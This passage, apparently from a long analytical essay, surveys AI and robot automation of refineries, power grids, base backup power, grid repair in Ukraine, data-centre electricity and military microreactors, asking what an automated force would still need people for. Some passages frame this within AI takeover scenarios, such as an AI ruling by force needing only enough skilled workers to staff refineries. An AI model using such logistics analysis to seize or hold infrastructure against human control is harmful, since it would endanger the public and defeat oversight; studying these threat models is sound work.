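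In January 2024 ENEOS and Preferred Networks moved on to automating the crude column, which every refinery has. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes a system that draws on 930 sensors, tracks 24 key measurements and adjusts 13 valves at once. It keeps the unit stable when the refinery switches crudes, which changes how much of the oil boils at each height. The companies reported that the unit ran more steadily and efficiently than under manual operation.

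The Kawasaki announcement does not list the jobs that people kept, but ENEOS's *Digitalization at refineries* shows that its refineries still rely on regular patrols and inspections. The company already has AI running a crude unit, but its target for automating operations with robots and AI is 2040. In February, ENEOS (2026) mentioned a nearer goal of introducing AI maintenance systems at nine refineries by fiscal 2026.

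Saudi Aramco is using several of Yokogawa's AI agents together at its Fadhili gas plant. They control the removal of acid gases, in which a liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and steam then drives them out. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Operators still had to step in, but much less often.

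American refineries have tended to leave people in charge. At the Big West refinery in Utah, an AI controller adjusts the heat and temperature of a column that removes butane. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) reported that senior operators checked the model's predictions beforehand. The supplier, Imubit, says in another case study that operators can switch off its controllers if they do not trust them.

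Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, tried an AI assistant on the coker at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. This is a different refinery from the giant one in Port Arthur that could supply the whole peacetime American military. Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant predicted five problems an average of 12 minutes before an alarm would have sounded, and that operators then dealt with them. That result is hard to judge without the number of false warnings and missed problems. Honeywell (2026) put the assistant on sale in March.

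In June 2026 Honeywell introduced a more ambitious system, Experion Cognition, after a live demonstration at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The trade press called it an autonomous control room. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes AI agents that act on the operator's behalf to handle abnormal conditions. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, a Honeywell director described a more limited system that explains the problem and makes changes "OK'd by the user". Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* reports an estimated potential efficiency gain of up to 20 percent, which the plant has not yet achieved.

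Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the systems or bought them, and they have little reason to publicise failures. Still, the systems at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki have stayed in routine use, which would be unlikely if the product kept going wrong. AI therefore seems able to control a running distillation unit about as well as good operators, and probably better. Starting up a unit is a different job, though, and the announcements describe only units that were already running.

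### Start-ups and emergencies

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. For hours they pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower while its outlet was closed. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower, and it was faulty, showing about 8 feet and falling when the real level was 158 feet. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

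An AI system that relied on that gauge could have made the same mistake. But one that also compared the flow into the tower with the flow out would have found that a great deal of liquid was missing. Software also doesn't get tired, and some of the operators were working their thirtieth twelve-hour shift in a row. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, Honeywell said that human factors contribute to 40 percent of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns. If that is right, software could make refineries much safer, although most incidents would still have other causes.

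Software has little data from which to learn how to start up a refinery unit, because a unit may run for years between start-ups. Each start-up also follows repairs that may have changed the equipment. Simulators help only as far as they include the faults that happen in real refineries, such as a stuck gauge or a valve that someone left closed.

Emergency shutdowns are more automatic than restarts. Safety systems, separate from the main controls, cut off fuel and feed when a pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. In June 2026 Mexico's new Olmeca refinery lost the on-site system that makes its steam and electricity. Its processing plants reached a safe condition, and two days later the refinery was restarting, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Mexico's Pemex restarting operations at Olmeca refinery after power failure* (2026). Most of the manual work comes during a restart, when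 field operators have to check drained lines, relight burners and set hundreds of valves in the right order.

Software can also help refinery operators by cutting the number of alarms. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes software that did this at the Petromidia refinery. Many alarms at a typical plant are repeats or need no action, so removing those makes the work easier without necessarily replacing any operators.

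### What happens in a turnaround

Coke builds up in furnace tubes, acids corrode pipes, and catalysts stop working. Refineries therefore shut each major unit for a turnaround every three to six years, and they start planning it one or two years ahead.

Operators first cool the unit, drain it and flush out the remaining oil and gas with steam or nitrogen. Crews then bolt steel plates into the pipes to cut the unit off from neighbouring units, and test the air inside before anyone enters. Scaffolders build platforms around and inside the towers. Cranes pull out heat exchangers, which can weigh many tonnes, so that cleaners can blast the tubes with water. Inspectors measure how much metal is left in the walls, and often find unexpected damage that changes the plan. Finally, the crews close everything, test it under pressure, remove the steel plates and hand the unit back to the operators.

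In autumn 2015 Irving Oil carried out the largest turnaround in the history of its Saint John refinery, Canada's biggest. It took about 60 days and 3,000 workers, or up to about 180,000 days of work, and cost around 200 million Canadian dollars. Smaller refineries need less. The one in Superior, Wisconsin, planned a five-week shutdown in 2018, five years after its cracker was last overhauled.

The Superior refinery exploded while it was shutting down for that turnaround. A valve in the cracker had worn away over the five years and let air mix with flammable vapour, and 36 people needed medical attention. An automated force could put off its turnarounds in wartime, as many refiners did during the pandemic in 2020, but this kind of wear would continue. Without people on site, an explosion would destroy only equipment, so the force might reasonably take more risk.

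AI can identify which refinery equipment needs attention, saving some unnecessary work. *Outperforming Through Volatility*, a presentation by the consultancy BCG, puts the savings from proven systems at 5 to 15 percent of maintenance costs. With savings of that size, workers still have to do most of the unbolting, lifting and welding.

The control systems need replacing too. ENEOS's Oita refinery had to renew the system that loads its ships because support for the software, including Windows, was ending. The refinery could stop loading for at most 48 hours, and the project took two years, according to the supplier, Yokogawa.

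### Robots in working plants

Robots at oil and gas sites mostly inspect and measure. In 2020 BP tried Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, on its Mad Dog oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. It read gauges and checked for corrosion and methane leaks. TotalEnergies tested a tracked robot on similar rounds at its gas plant in Shetland. Crawlers with magnetic wheels climb tanks and boilers and measure the steel's thickness with ultrasound. Small drones in protective cages fly inside vessels so inspectors do not have to climb in.

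ENEOS already uses drones to inspect tall or narrow places at several sites, but it presents patrols by mobile robots as a future use. One obstacle is that a spark from an ordinary robot's motor or battery can ignite leaking gas. Manufacturers sell models certified for explosive atmospheres, but the protection makes them heavier and more expensive.

Machines also do some of the dirtiest physical jobs. Many refineries cut the coke out of coker drums with remotely controlled water jets, and contractors use similar equipment to clean heat exchangers. These machines do one task in a fixed place, usually with a person at the controls. It is much harder to find published accounts of robots that can replace a leaking gasket or a pump bearing in a working refinery without human help.

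A refinery designed for robots might not need such skilled robots. A large refinery has tens of thousands of valves, and people turn most of them by hand because a motor on each would cost too much. A force short of people could pay for the motors. The Norwegian oil company Equinor took this approach offshore with Oseberg H, a platform with no living quarters that needs only one or two maintenance visits a year. Industrial gas companies already run many plants that separate oxygen from air by remote control, with nobody on site at night.

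Both examples work partly because their processes are simple. Oseberg H sends its oil to a nearby staffed platform for processing, and an air separation plant has a clean feed that never changes. Crude oil is dirty and corrosive, and it varies from one cargo to the next. A plant with only a crude column would be the easiest refinery to design for robots, but its column and furnace would still need turnarounds.

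### When the staff walk out or the company locks them out

Strikes and lockouts give some idea of what happens when a refinery's regular workers leave. French refinery workers went on strike over pay in late September 2022, first at ExxonMobil's sites and then at TotalEnergies'. At their peak, the strikes shut down more than 60 percent of France's refining capacity, about 740,000 barrels a day. By mid-October, almost a third of petrol stations were short of at least one fuel. ExxonMobil's workers soon settled, but the strike at some of TotalEnergies' refineries lasted into November.

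The government used requisition orders, which oblige named people to work or face up to six months in prison. It began with ExxonMobil's fuel depot at Port-Jérôme in Normandy on 12 October and a TotalEnergies depot near Dunkirk the next day. The orders required only a few workers to get stored fuel moving and did not restart the refineries. They were limited partly because a French court had suspended a 2010 order covering almost the whole staff of the Grandpuits refinery, on the grounds that it amounted to restoring normal service.

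The lost capacity shows how much power the workers had, but not how many of them were needed to run the equipment. At some sites the strikers held back deliveries, and a refinery has to slow down or stop once its tanks are full, however well its controls work. French law also forbids employers from replacing strikers with temporary workers.

ExxonMobil locked out about 650 union members at its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, on 1 May 2021, and they did not accept its contract until February 2022. The refinery, which could process 369,000 barrels a day, kept running throughout the lockout with managers, engineers and other replacement workers at the controls. ExxonMobil had trained them beforehand, and many already knew the plant.

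The Co-op refinery in Regina, Canada, also kept running after it locked out more than 700 workers in December 2019. Replacements who lived in a camp inside the fence operated it for over six months, and helicopters flew people and supplies over the picket lines.

These refineries could do without particular workers, but they still needed skilled people. An AI that ruled by force, as in the takeover scenarios, would need to win over only enough skilled workers to fill the shifts. Software that let less experienced people do the job, as Honeywell advertises, would make replacements even easier to find.

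Refinery workers can be harder to replace during maintenance. When American refinery workers went on strike in February 2015, most of the affected plants kept running with managers and other replacements. But Tesoro's refinery in Martinez, California, was already partly down for maintenance, and the company shut the rest.

### How much of the work software could remove

Steady control of a running unit is the part of refinery work closest to full automation, and the repairs in a turnaround are the furthest from it. Field operators' work is in between, since robots can already do some of the rounds but little of the manual work. The control room accounts for only a small share of the labour, so automating it would remove few workers. The figures below are rough guesses for a refinery that processes 200,000 barrels a day, and they leave out engineers, managers and guards.

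| Work | Basis of the guess | Full-time jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control room | 8 seats, 5 people for each | 40 |
| Field operation | 24 posts, 5 people for each | 120 |
| Laboratory | | 25 |
| Everyday maintenance | Staff and contractors | 250 |
| Turnarounds | 2,000 people for 40 days every 5 years | 73 |

The turnaround figure is based on 80,000 days of work spread over five years, at 220 working days per person per year. The total for all items is about 510 jobs. Replacing everyone in the control room with AI would remove 8 percent of them. If robots also did half of the field operators' work, the reduction would be 20 percent. Everyday maintenance is by far the largest item, and it uses many of the same skills as a turnaround.

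Turnarounds need few workers on average but many at once, so a force with several refineries could move one crew between them. The optimistic estimate is that supplying jet fuel in a Pacific war would take sixteen average refineries, which would need about three turnarounds a year. At 40 days each, these would keep a crew of 2,000 busy for little more than four months. Everyday maintenance would need about 4,000 more people, and bomb damage would add to both kinds of work.

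A total of a few thousand workers is close to the number Cotra suggested might be enough to keep a mostly robotic economy going. The unskilled workers she describes, who get instructions through earpieces, could probably put up scaffolding and undo bolts, but someone who has never welded will not make a safe joint in a high-pressure pipe on the first day, however good the instructions are.

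## Military bases and the public power grid

Producing electricity takes fewer people than refining fuel. A 600-megawatt gas-fired power station may have about 30 permanent staff, while a refinery that processes 200,000 barrels a day needs roughly 500 workers. But military bases get nearly all their electricity from public grids, and storms and enemies can bring down the power lines.

A force that fights from a distance depends heavily on its home bases. Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson (2026), in *Powering the Fight*, point out that American cyber units already attack from bases in the United States, and that drones controlled from those bases support special forces abroad. An automated force might also keep its largest computers at home, in which case a blackout there could affect its machines overseas.

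### From the power line to the backup generator

A utility's high-voltage line usually ends at a substation on or near the base. Smaller lines carry the power from there to another transformer near each building. Bases often leave this equipment alone until it breaks, a practice that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls "run to failure".

The Defense Science Board once estimated that 99 percent of the electricity used on American bases comes from off base. The figure was already several years old when OODA Loop's *Hacks on Gas (and the Grid)* repeated it in 2014. It probably still holds, since *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026) says that almost none of the bases' power comes from sources the Pentagon owns and controls. The paper puts the Pentagon's share of national electricity use at close to 1 percent, which would be an average of 4 to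 5 gigawatts.

When the grid fails, a battery powers the computers in an important building for a few minutes while a diesel generator starts and an automatic switch connects it to the building. Fort Carson in Colorado has backup generation for 93 critical facilities, according to the U.S. Army's *Black Start tests Fort Carson resiliency*. Workers have to test, service and refuel all of this equipment.

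A microgrid is a local network of generators, batteries and loads that can run while cut off from the public grid. It can use its generators more efficiently than separate buildings can. Suppose ten buildings each need 100 kilowatts on average and each has a 300-kilowatt generator. If each building powers itself, all ten generators run at a third of their capacity. A microgrid could carry the whole load with four generators running at 83 percent, leaving six in reserve.

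The Department of War's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* includes a microgrid for an Army Reserve centre in California that has no generation of its own. The microgrid has to keep the centre going for at least 14 days, which can take a lot of diesel on a bigger site. A large generator gets about 4 kWh from a litre, so a base with critical loads of 10 megawatts would burn

10,000 × 24 × 14 ÷ 4 = 840,000 litres,

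or 28 road tankers. Solar panels with a peak output of 10 megawatts would average about 2 megawatts and save a fifth of that fuel.

A few bases have larger sources of power. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a 50-megawatt plant at Schofield Barracks in Hawaii burns several kinds of fuel, can start without the grid, and can supply three Army sites.

### A legal target of 99.9 percent

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to make energy available to every base's critical missions at least 99.9 percent of the time by 30 September 2030. That allows 8.8 hours without power a year. For the most important missions, the standard can be as strict as 99.9999 percent, which allows 32 seconds a year. Backup power counts toward the standard, so a base can still meet it during much longer public grid outages if its generators work.

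Critical missions can include airfields, radars, missile fields and cyber operations, but not housing. The law covers electricity, natural gas, steam, and heated and chilled water. It does not cover fuel for aircraft, ships and vehicles, so a base could meet the target even if its fuel depot were empty.

A yearly percentage is a poor measure of the long outages that matter most in a war. During a winter storm in February 2021, 12 of the 15 military installations in Texas lost power for several days. Without working backup, a three-day outage would use up eight years of the 99.9 percent allowance. Typhoon Mawar cut power to 98 percent of customers on Guam in May 2023, and a week later the utility had reconnected only about a quarter of the island. Andersen Air Force Base used its own generators and fuel to fly its resupply missions. Dockery and colleagues describe both cases and add that no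 American law requires a utility to reconnect a base before an ordinary customer.

### Switching the power off on purpose

A black start normally means restarting a power plant or grid without outside power after a total outage. American law also uses the term for an exercise in which a base cuts off its outside energy before it turns on its backup generators. Each military department must hold at least five of these exercises a year through fiscal 2032, and none may last more than five days.

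MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the power-outage exercises and has run them at 33 bases, for up to 15 hours at a time. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* describes the failures they exposed. Some backup batteries were too old to last until the generators took over, so whole rooms of communications equipment lost power. Some generators failed because nobody had serviced them, or because nobody refuelled them during the outage. Staff sometimes discovered that a generator supplied only part of their building. Emergency circuits often left out the air conditioning, so computer rooms overheated and the equipment shut down. At one base, pressure dropped when a switch reset, which set off the fire-suppression system and covered a hangar in foam.

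Routine tests had missed many of these faults. Gest (2025) explained in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* that some bases ran their generators for a few minutes each month without fully disconnecting the buildings from the grid, so nobody knew what the generators would power in an outage. In the exercises, drinking water sometimes ran out, sewage overflowed and communication towers lost power. Some bases had no petrol for their vehicles, presumably because the pumps had stopped. Electricity and fuel supplies can therefore fail together even where the tanks are full.

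A force without people would not have to deal with sewage, but it would depend on batteries, generators, cooling and fuel pumps as much as any other force. The manager of the Army's programme told Gest that most of the faults are easy to correct once someone finds them. Software could test for many of them continuously, which might make an automated base more reliable than today's bases in a short outage.

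Blackout exercises probably make bases look better prepared than they are, because people know about them in advance. Fort Stewart in Georgia and a nearby airfield each tested one circuit a month beforehand and repaired the generators that gave trouble, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*. Camp Humphreys in South Korea cut the power to selected facilities for eight hours (DVIDS's *No power, no problem*). An exercise that short can't show whether a base would still be getting diesel in the second week of an outage. Drawing on 26 interviews with defence, energy and government specialists, Santos (2026) found that bases seldom check their backup supplies and that the person in charge of energy often has another job (*The Hidden Security Challenge*).

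Restarting a public grid is harder than starting a base's generators. A large coal or nuclear plant needs power for its pumps and fans before it can produce any. Operators therefore begin with a hydroelectric station, or a small gas turbine with its own diesel starter, and use it to energise a line to the next plant. They reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply. With their equipment intact and help from France and Morocco, Spain and Portugal restarted their grids this way after the blackout of 28 April 2025 and had reconnected nearly everyone by the next morning.

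### How many people run a power plant

Staffing varies greatly with the type of plant. These are typical round figures for large plants in rich countries, and any one plant may differ from them by a factor of two.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Permanent staff | Staff per MW of capacity | Staff per MW of average output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Hydroelectric | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
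| Solar | 500 | 15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The last column assumes that nuclear plants average 92 percent of their capacity, gas 60 percent, hydroelectric 40 percent and solar 25 percent. Solar plants need the fewest people per unit of capacity, but they produce nothing at night, so gas plants need fewer people to produce the same amount of electricity.

At these rates, gas plants supplying 4.5 gigawatts, enough for all the American bases, would need about 375 people. Nuclear plants would need about 2,900. The refineries that make the military's peacetime fuel would need about 1,300 on the earlier estimate. These figures exclude the people who drill wells or mine uranium, and the contractors who come in for overhauls.

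Solar farms and many hydroelectric stations already run by remote control. A few people can watch dozens of sites, and technicians visit to replace a failed inverter or clear a blocked water intake. Utilities also start small gas turbines remotely when demand peaks. Larger gas plants, which use the turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, usually keep a few operators on each shift.

Nuclear plants are the exception because they employ large staffs. American rules require at least four licensed operators for a single running reactor, but operators are a small part of the workforce. Most of the rest are guards, maintenance crews, chemists, radiation specialists and engineers. Before the war, the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine had about 11,000 employees for 5.7 gigawatts of capacity, or about 1.9 per megawatt.

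Power lines need about three times as many workers per megawatt as gas plants do. The United States has roughly 125,000 people who install and repair them, or about one for every 4 megawatts of average demand. Their work is spread across a continent, often up a pole or in a flooded street, and cannot be done from a remote control room.

### Control rooms in the spring of 2020

In March 2020, New York's grid operator feared that COVID-19 could infect its control-room staff all at once. About three dozen people agreed to live in trailers beside its two control centres near Albany. They stayed for weeks, apart from their families and other employees. Several other grid operators and some power plants did the same.

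These few dozen people balanced supply and demand for a state of nearly 20 million. They had a great deal of help from software, which already calculated every five minutes how much each power plant should produce. But the operators in the trailers relied on power plants and local utilities, which had their own control rooms, to carry out their instructions, so the state probably needed several hundred operators in all.

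The lock-ins were necessary because the operators were hard to replace. They hold a professional certificate, and most train for many months on their own network before working alone. They need to know, for example, which line will overload if another one fails on a hot afternoon. American regulators accepted the pandemic that month as a reason for using operators without a current certificate, but the organizations that run the grid still preferred to house their existing staff in trailers rather than bring in new people.

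Someone who wanted to control New York's electricity would need the cooperation of a small group of control room staff with rare skills. An AI that learned those skills could replace them without any robots, so the control room is one of the easiest parts of the energy system to automate.

It would also remove very few workers. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York and neighbouring states in 2012, utilities brought in more than 60,000 people from across North America to help restore power.

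### Repairing Ukraine's grid

Russia began mass attacks on Ukraine's grid in October 2022. The International Energy Agency estimated that in the first winter Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity and damaged about half its large substations. Strikes in the spring of 2024 took out another 9 gigawatts, about half of peak winter demand. In January 2026, during a severe cold spell, Ukraine's government declared a state of emergency in the energy sector.

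Attacks on power lines can force an undamaged power plant to shut down. In November 2022, all of Ukraine's nuclear plants lost outside power at the same time, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, said had never happened before. The IAEA also reported that the three plants still producing electricity, which have nine reactors in total, lowered their output as a precaution during attacks twice in less than two weeks.

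In the first winter, Ukraine's transmission company had about 70 repair crews, some 1,000 people in all, working around the clock, and regional utilities had thousands more workers. Crews could often restring a line or bypass a wrecked switch within days. The work was dangerous, partly because Russia sometimes struck the same site again while crews were there. By late 2025 the war had killed more than 160 Ukrainian energy workers.

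Large transformers take far longer to replace. One for the main network can weigh 200 tonnes and has to travel by special rail wagon or trailer. Manufacturers build each to order, and by the mid-2020s buyers often waited two years or more. American utilities that serve military bases are short of transformers too. Transformers donated to Ukraine often don't fit its main network, which runs at 330 and 750 kilovolts, while most of Europe uses 220 and 400. Lithuania was able to send one because its network also had 330-kilovolt equipment.

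Suppose attacks destroy three large transformers a month and factories deliver one. A reserve of 20 would then last

20 ÷ (3 − 1) = 10 months.

Better protection or another factory would extend this, but more repair crews, human or robotic, would not. Ukraine has surrounded transformers with wire cages full of stones to stop fragments, and built concrete shelters over some of them against drones. It has also installed small gas generators in many places, imported power from the European Union and received donated parts from a retired Lithuanian power station. An automated force could copy all of this except the imports and donations, which require allies with working industries.

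### A nuclear plant running on diesel

Attacks on the grid have continued this winter, and the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia plant is especially exposed. Ten high-voltage lines connected it to the grid before the war, according to the IAEA, but only one did by November 2026. The plant's managers and the IAEA told Reuters that it lost outside power on 8 November (*Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply*, 2026).

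The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost all outside power again early on 25 November 2026, reportedly because of military activity, and four diesel generators started automatically. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that the IAEA had confirmed the plant was running on diesel. This was its 28th such loss since the invasion. The 12th was on 13 December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*, so the first 12 losses occurred over almost four years and the next 16 in less than a year.

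All six reactors have been shut down for at least four years, but their fuel still gives off heat. Each reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. By a standard approximation, it gives off about 14 megawatts one day after shutdown and half a megawatt after four years. The staff could therefore switch off the cooling pumps, let the temperature rise slowly and run the pumps only from time to time. If the reactors had been running the day before, the staff would have had to remove about thirty times as much heat.

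To save fuel, the staff shut down two of the four generators and turned off the heating in freezing weather. If the remaining two supplied 2 megawatts in total, they burned about 12,000 litres a day, which adds up to four to five road tankers over the whole outage. On 26 November the IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. A crew repaired the line under the ninth local ceasefire the agency had arranged, finishing on 5 December, about a day before those ten days were up. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) noted that the agency was still working on a delivery of diesel.

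Getting safe access to a damaged power line can take much longer than repairing it. An outage at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant that ended in September lasted 18 days, and repairs required a ceasefire and mine clearance (World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026)). In June, after months of negotiation and work, crews finished repairing the plant's main line but could not use it because a substation 100 kilometres away was damaged, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026).

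Robots could in principle start grid repairs without waiting for a ceasefire, since no lives would be at risk. But a crane working in the open is an easy target whether a person or a robot operates it, and replacing a army's lost cranes may take longer than waiting for a ceasefire would have.

### Electricity for a million AI agents

Computing could use far more electricity than an automated force's small drones. Suppose the force runs a million AI agents, meaning copies of an AI model that each work through tasks on their own. A current AI chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Twenty agents per chip is a reasonable guess for a large model, which gives

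1,000,000 ÷ 20 × 2 kW = 100,000 kW = 100 megawatts.

Such a data centre would use 2.4 gigawatt-hours a day, more than the first charge of ten million Ukrainian drones would take. In a year it would use 876 gigawatt-hours, 27 times the higher estimate for the whole drone fleet. The number of agents per chip is very uncertain, because it depends on the size of the model and how much text each agent keeps in memory. But even at a hundred agents per chip, the data centre would use over five times as much electricity as the drones.

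Backing up 100 megawatts with diesel would take 600,000 litres a day, or twenty road tankers. Finding the power can also be difficult because bases now compete for it with commercial data centres, as Santos notes. American utilities faced a load of about this size in December 1941, when a planned expansion of aluminium production in Arkansas needed 120 megawatts and the whole state had only 100. Emanuel and colleagues recount that eleven utilities agreed within days to pool their power, though they still had to build lines to share it.

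Flying a force's drones would take far fewer than a million agents. On the earlier assumptions, Ukraine's small drones make about 440,000 flights a day. If each flight lasts half an hour, about 9,000 drones are in the air at any moment, and running one agent for each would take less than a megawatt. The rest of the million agents would do other work, such as planning, studying intelligence or designing weapons.

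Drones can also carry their own computers. A computer that can recognise and follow a vehicle draws about 10 watts, compared with the 100 to 150 watts needed to keep a small quadcopter in the air, so it shortens each flight by 6 to 9 percent. But it lets the drone finish its attack when jamming cuts the radio link or a blackout stops the data centre. A computer this small can't run a large model, and a person or another system still has to decide where to send the drone.

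That decision could come from a server in a truck. Eight AI chips would draw 16 kilowatts and run about 160 agents, using 384 kWh a day. A diesel generator that makes 3 kWh per litre would need 128 litres a day, or 0.5 percent of what the Stryker brigade in Iraq burned. The truck would be easier to find than a drone team, because the server and generator would give off more than 50 kilowatts of heat, about five times as much as a small petrol generator at full output. Still, the brigade could keep several such trucks and move them often.

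Onboard and truck-mounted computers could therefore handle most of the computing needed in battle, using a modest amount of fuel. Training new models is much harder to disperse. A training run that used 100 megawatts for 100 days would take 240 gigawatt-hours, and it would need very fast links between the chips. A force could train a model before a war and copy it to every vehicle. If it then lost its large data centres, it could keep fighting with the models it had, but it would be slower to adapt them when the enemy changed its jammers or camouflage.

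## Small nuclear reactors for military bases

A base that loses the public grid usually switches to diesel, and can burn dozens of tanker loads in two weeks. A microreactor is a nuclear reactor of up to a few tens of megawatts, small enough to build in a factory and move. It could run for years on its initial fuel, and would eliminate more fuel deliveries than any other proposal. The US Army expects its contractors to build more than 20, though none is running on a base yet.

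### How the designs work

A reactor splits uranium atoms, and each split releases heat and neutrons that split more atoms. The heat drives an engine, usually a turbine, that turns a generator. Splitting one gram of uranium releases about 23,000 kWh of heat, as much as burning 2,300 litres of diesel.

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Large power plants use fuel enriched to about 5 percent. Small reactors need richer fuel because a larger share of their neutrons escapes through the surface. Pele, a prototype that the company BWXT is building for the Pentagon, will use fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent at which uranium counts as highly enriched.

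BWXT's brochure *Project Pele* (2026) describes the prototype's fuel as uranium kernels the size of poppy seeds, each in a layered ceramic shell. A soft carbon layer leaves room for the gases that fission produces, and hard layers of carbon and silicon carbide hold them in. The particles, known as TRISO, keep nearly all of their radioactive contents up to about 1,600 °C. The manufacturer presses thousands of them into each fuel compact, and Pele's core holds 40,000 compacts.

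Like the reactors at Zaporizhzhia, a microreactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but much less than they do. BWXT's larger design turns 60 megawatts of heat into 20 of electricity. At the same ratio, Pele would need 4.5 megawatts of heat to make 1.5 of electricity. It would give off roughly 300 kilowatts of heat just after shutdown and about 20 kilowatts a day later. That is little enough to pass through the reactor's walls into the surrounding air without pumps, which engineers call passive cooling. The chain reaction also slows by itself if the fuel gets too hot.

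Pele carries heat from the reactor to the engine by pumping gas through the core. Some other designs use heat pipes, which are sealed tubes containing a little sodium. The sodium boils at the hot end, condenses at the cool end and flows back along a wick, so it needs no pump.

Pele fits into four 20-foot shipping containers, which can travel by truck, train or C-17 transport aircraft. The Associated Press' *Advanced nuclear reactor in Idaho first to reach critical milestone, feds say* (2026) includes a February photograph of the energy secretary with the head of another company, Valar Atomics, aboard a C-17 carrying a Valar microreactor without its fuel. Pele will also travel without fuel, which workers will load at the site. Moving it after it has run will be harder, because the core will be intensely radioactive and need heavy shielding.

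The Project Pele reactor should run for up to three years without refuelling, according to Exchange Monitor's *Project Pele work gets off the ground with core reactor build*. Westinghouse expects its eVinci reactor to run for eight years without refuelling.

### Pele, Janus and the 2028 deadline

In 2020 the Pentagon gave three companies contracts to design the Pele reactor, and in 2022 it chose BWXT to build it. Nuclear News' *Project Pele progress* (2025) reports that in August 2023 Jeff Waksman, a Pentagon official, hoped to turn the reactor on before the end of 2025. The fuel reached Idaho National Laboratory in November 2025, but the reactor is now due to start in 2028. In May 2026 BWXT still planned to ship it to Idaho during 2027.

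The Army launched a larger programme, Janus, in October 2025. It named nine candidate bases that November and chose five companies and five bases on 26 August 2026. World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* (2026) describes the designs. The outputs below are the developers' approximate figures.

| Company | First base | Cooling | Electricity per reactor (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
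| Antares | Fort Bragg, North Carolina | Sodium heat pipes | 1 |
| BWXT | Fort Campbell, Kentucky | Gas | 20 |
| General Atomics | Fort Hood, Texas | Liquid metal | 5, perhaps up to 20 |
| Radiant | Fort Benning, Georgia | Gas | 1 |
| Westinghouse | Fort Drum, New York | Heat pipes | 5 |

The companies will own and operate the reactors. Together they can receive up to $2.2 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2031, but only as they reach technical milestones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). They must also invest their own money. Waksman, who now helps run the Army's bases and energy supply, told reporters that the Army chose five companies in case one or more fail.

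The bases will stay connected to the grid, and the reactors will not meet all their power needs. Most of the reactors will make less than 20 megawatts each, but even 20 reactors of that size would make only 400 megawatts in total, less than a tenth of what the Pentagon's bases use.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order requires an Army-regulated reactor to be operating on a domestic military base by 30 September 2028. BWXT expects to break ground at Fort Campbell only in late 2028 and to start that reactor in the early 2030s. The company says Pele is on track to meet the order instead, but Pele's tests will take place at a national laboratory, not a military base, so the Army would have to move it or interpret the order broadly.

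That leaves the other four companies with less than two years. BWXT began making Pele's core in July 2025 and expects electricity in 2028, about three years later. A company that took about three years from its Janus award would finish in 2029, so the Army will probably miss the deadline unless work on one of the smaller designs goes unusually well.

In June 2026, Antares' Mark-0 became the first reactor in an Energy Department pilot programme to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*, 2026). Three more advanced reactors had done the same by 4 July, the date Trump had set (Patel, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). Westinghouse then completed criticality tests of its eVinci reactor in Nevada.

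The Antares and Westinghouse tests were at "zero power", meaning that the chain reaction was too weak to produce useful heat. They confirmed the physicists' calculations of the core but could not show whether the cooling system, turbine and welds would last for years at high temperature. Waksman said the Army wanted more than reactors "capable of turning on for a brief demonstration". Antares plans to make electricity with its next reactor, Mark-1. Patel (2026) reports in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* that the company signed a multi-year agreement with BWXT in October to make fuel, but the federal review of the reactor was still under way.

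### How much diesel three megawatts would replace

Antares and Radiant plan to deliver their reactors in sets of three. Suppose three one-megawatt reactors run at full output 90 percent of the time. In a year they would produce

3,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 23.7 million kWh.

A large diesel generator makes about 4 kWh per litre, so the reactors would replace 5.9 million litres of diesel a year. That is about 200 road tankers, or 16 full fuel convoys like those the Army ran in Iraq. At the casualty rate the Army study estimated for Iraq, ending those convoys would prevent one casualty every two or three years.

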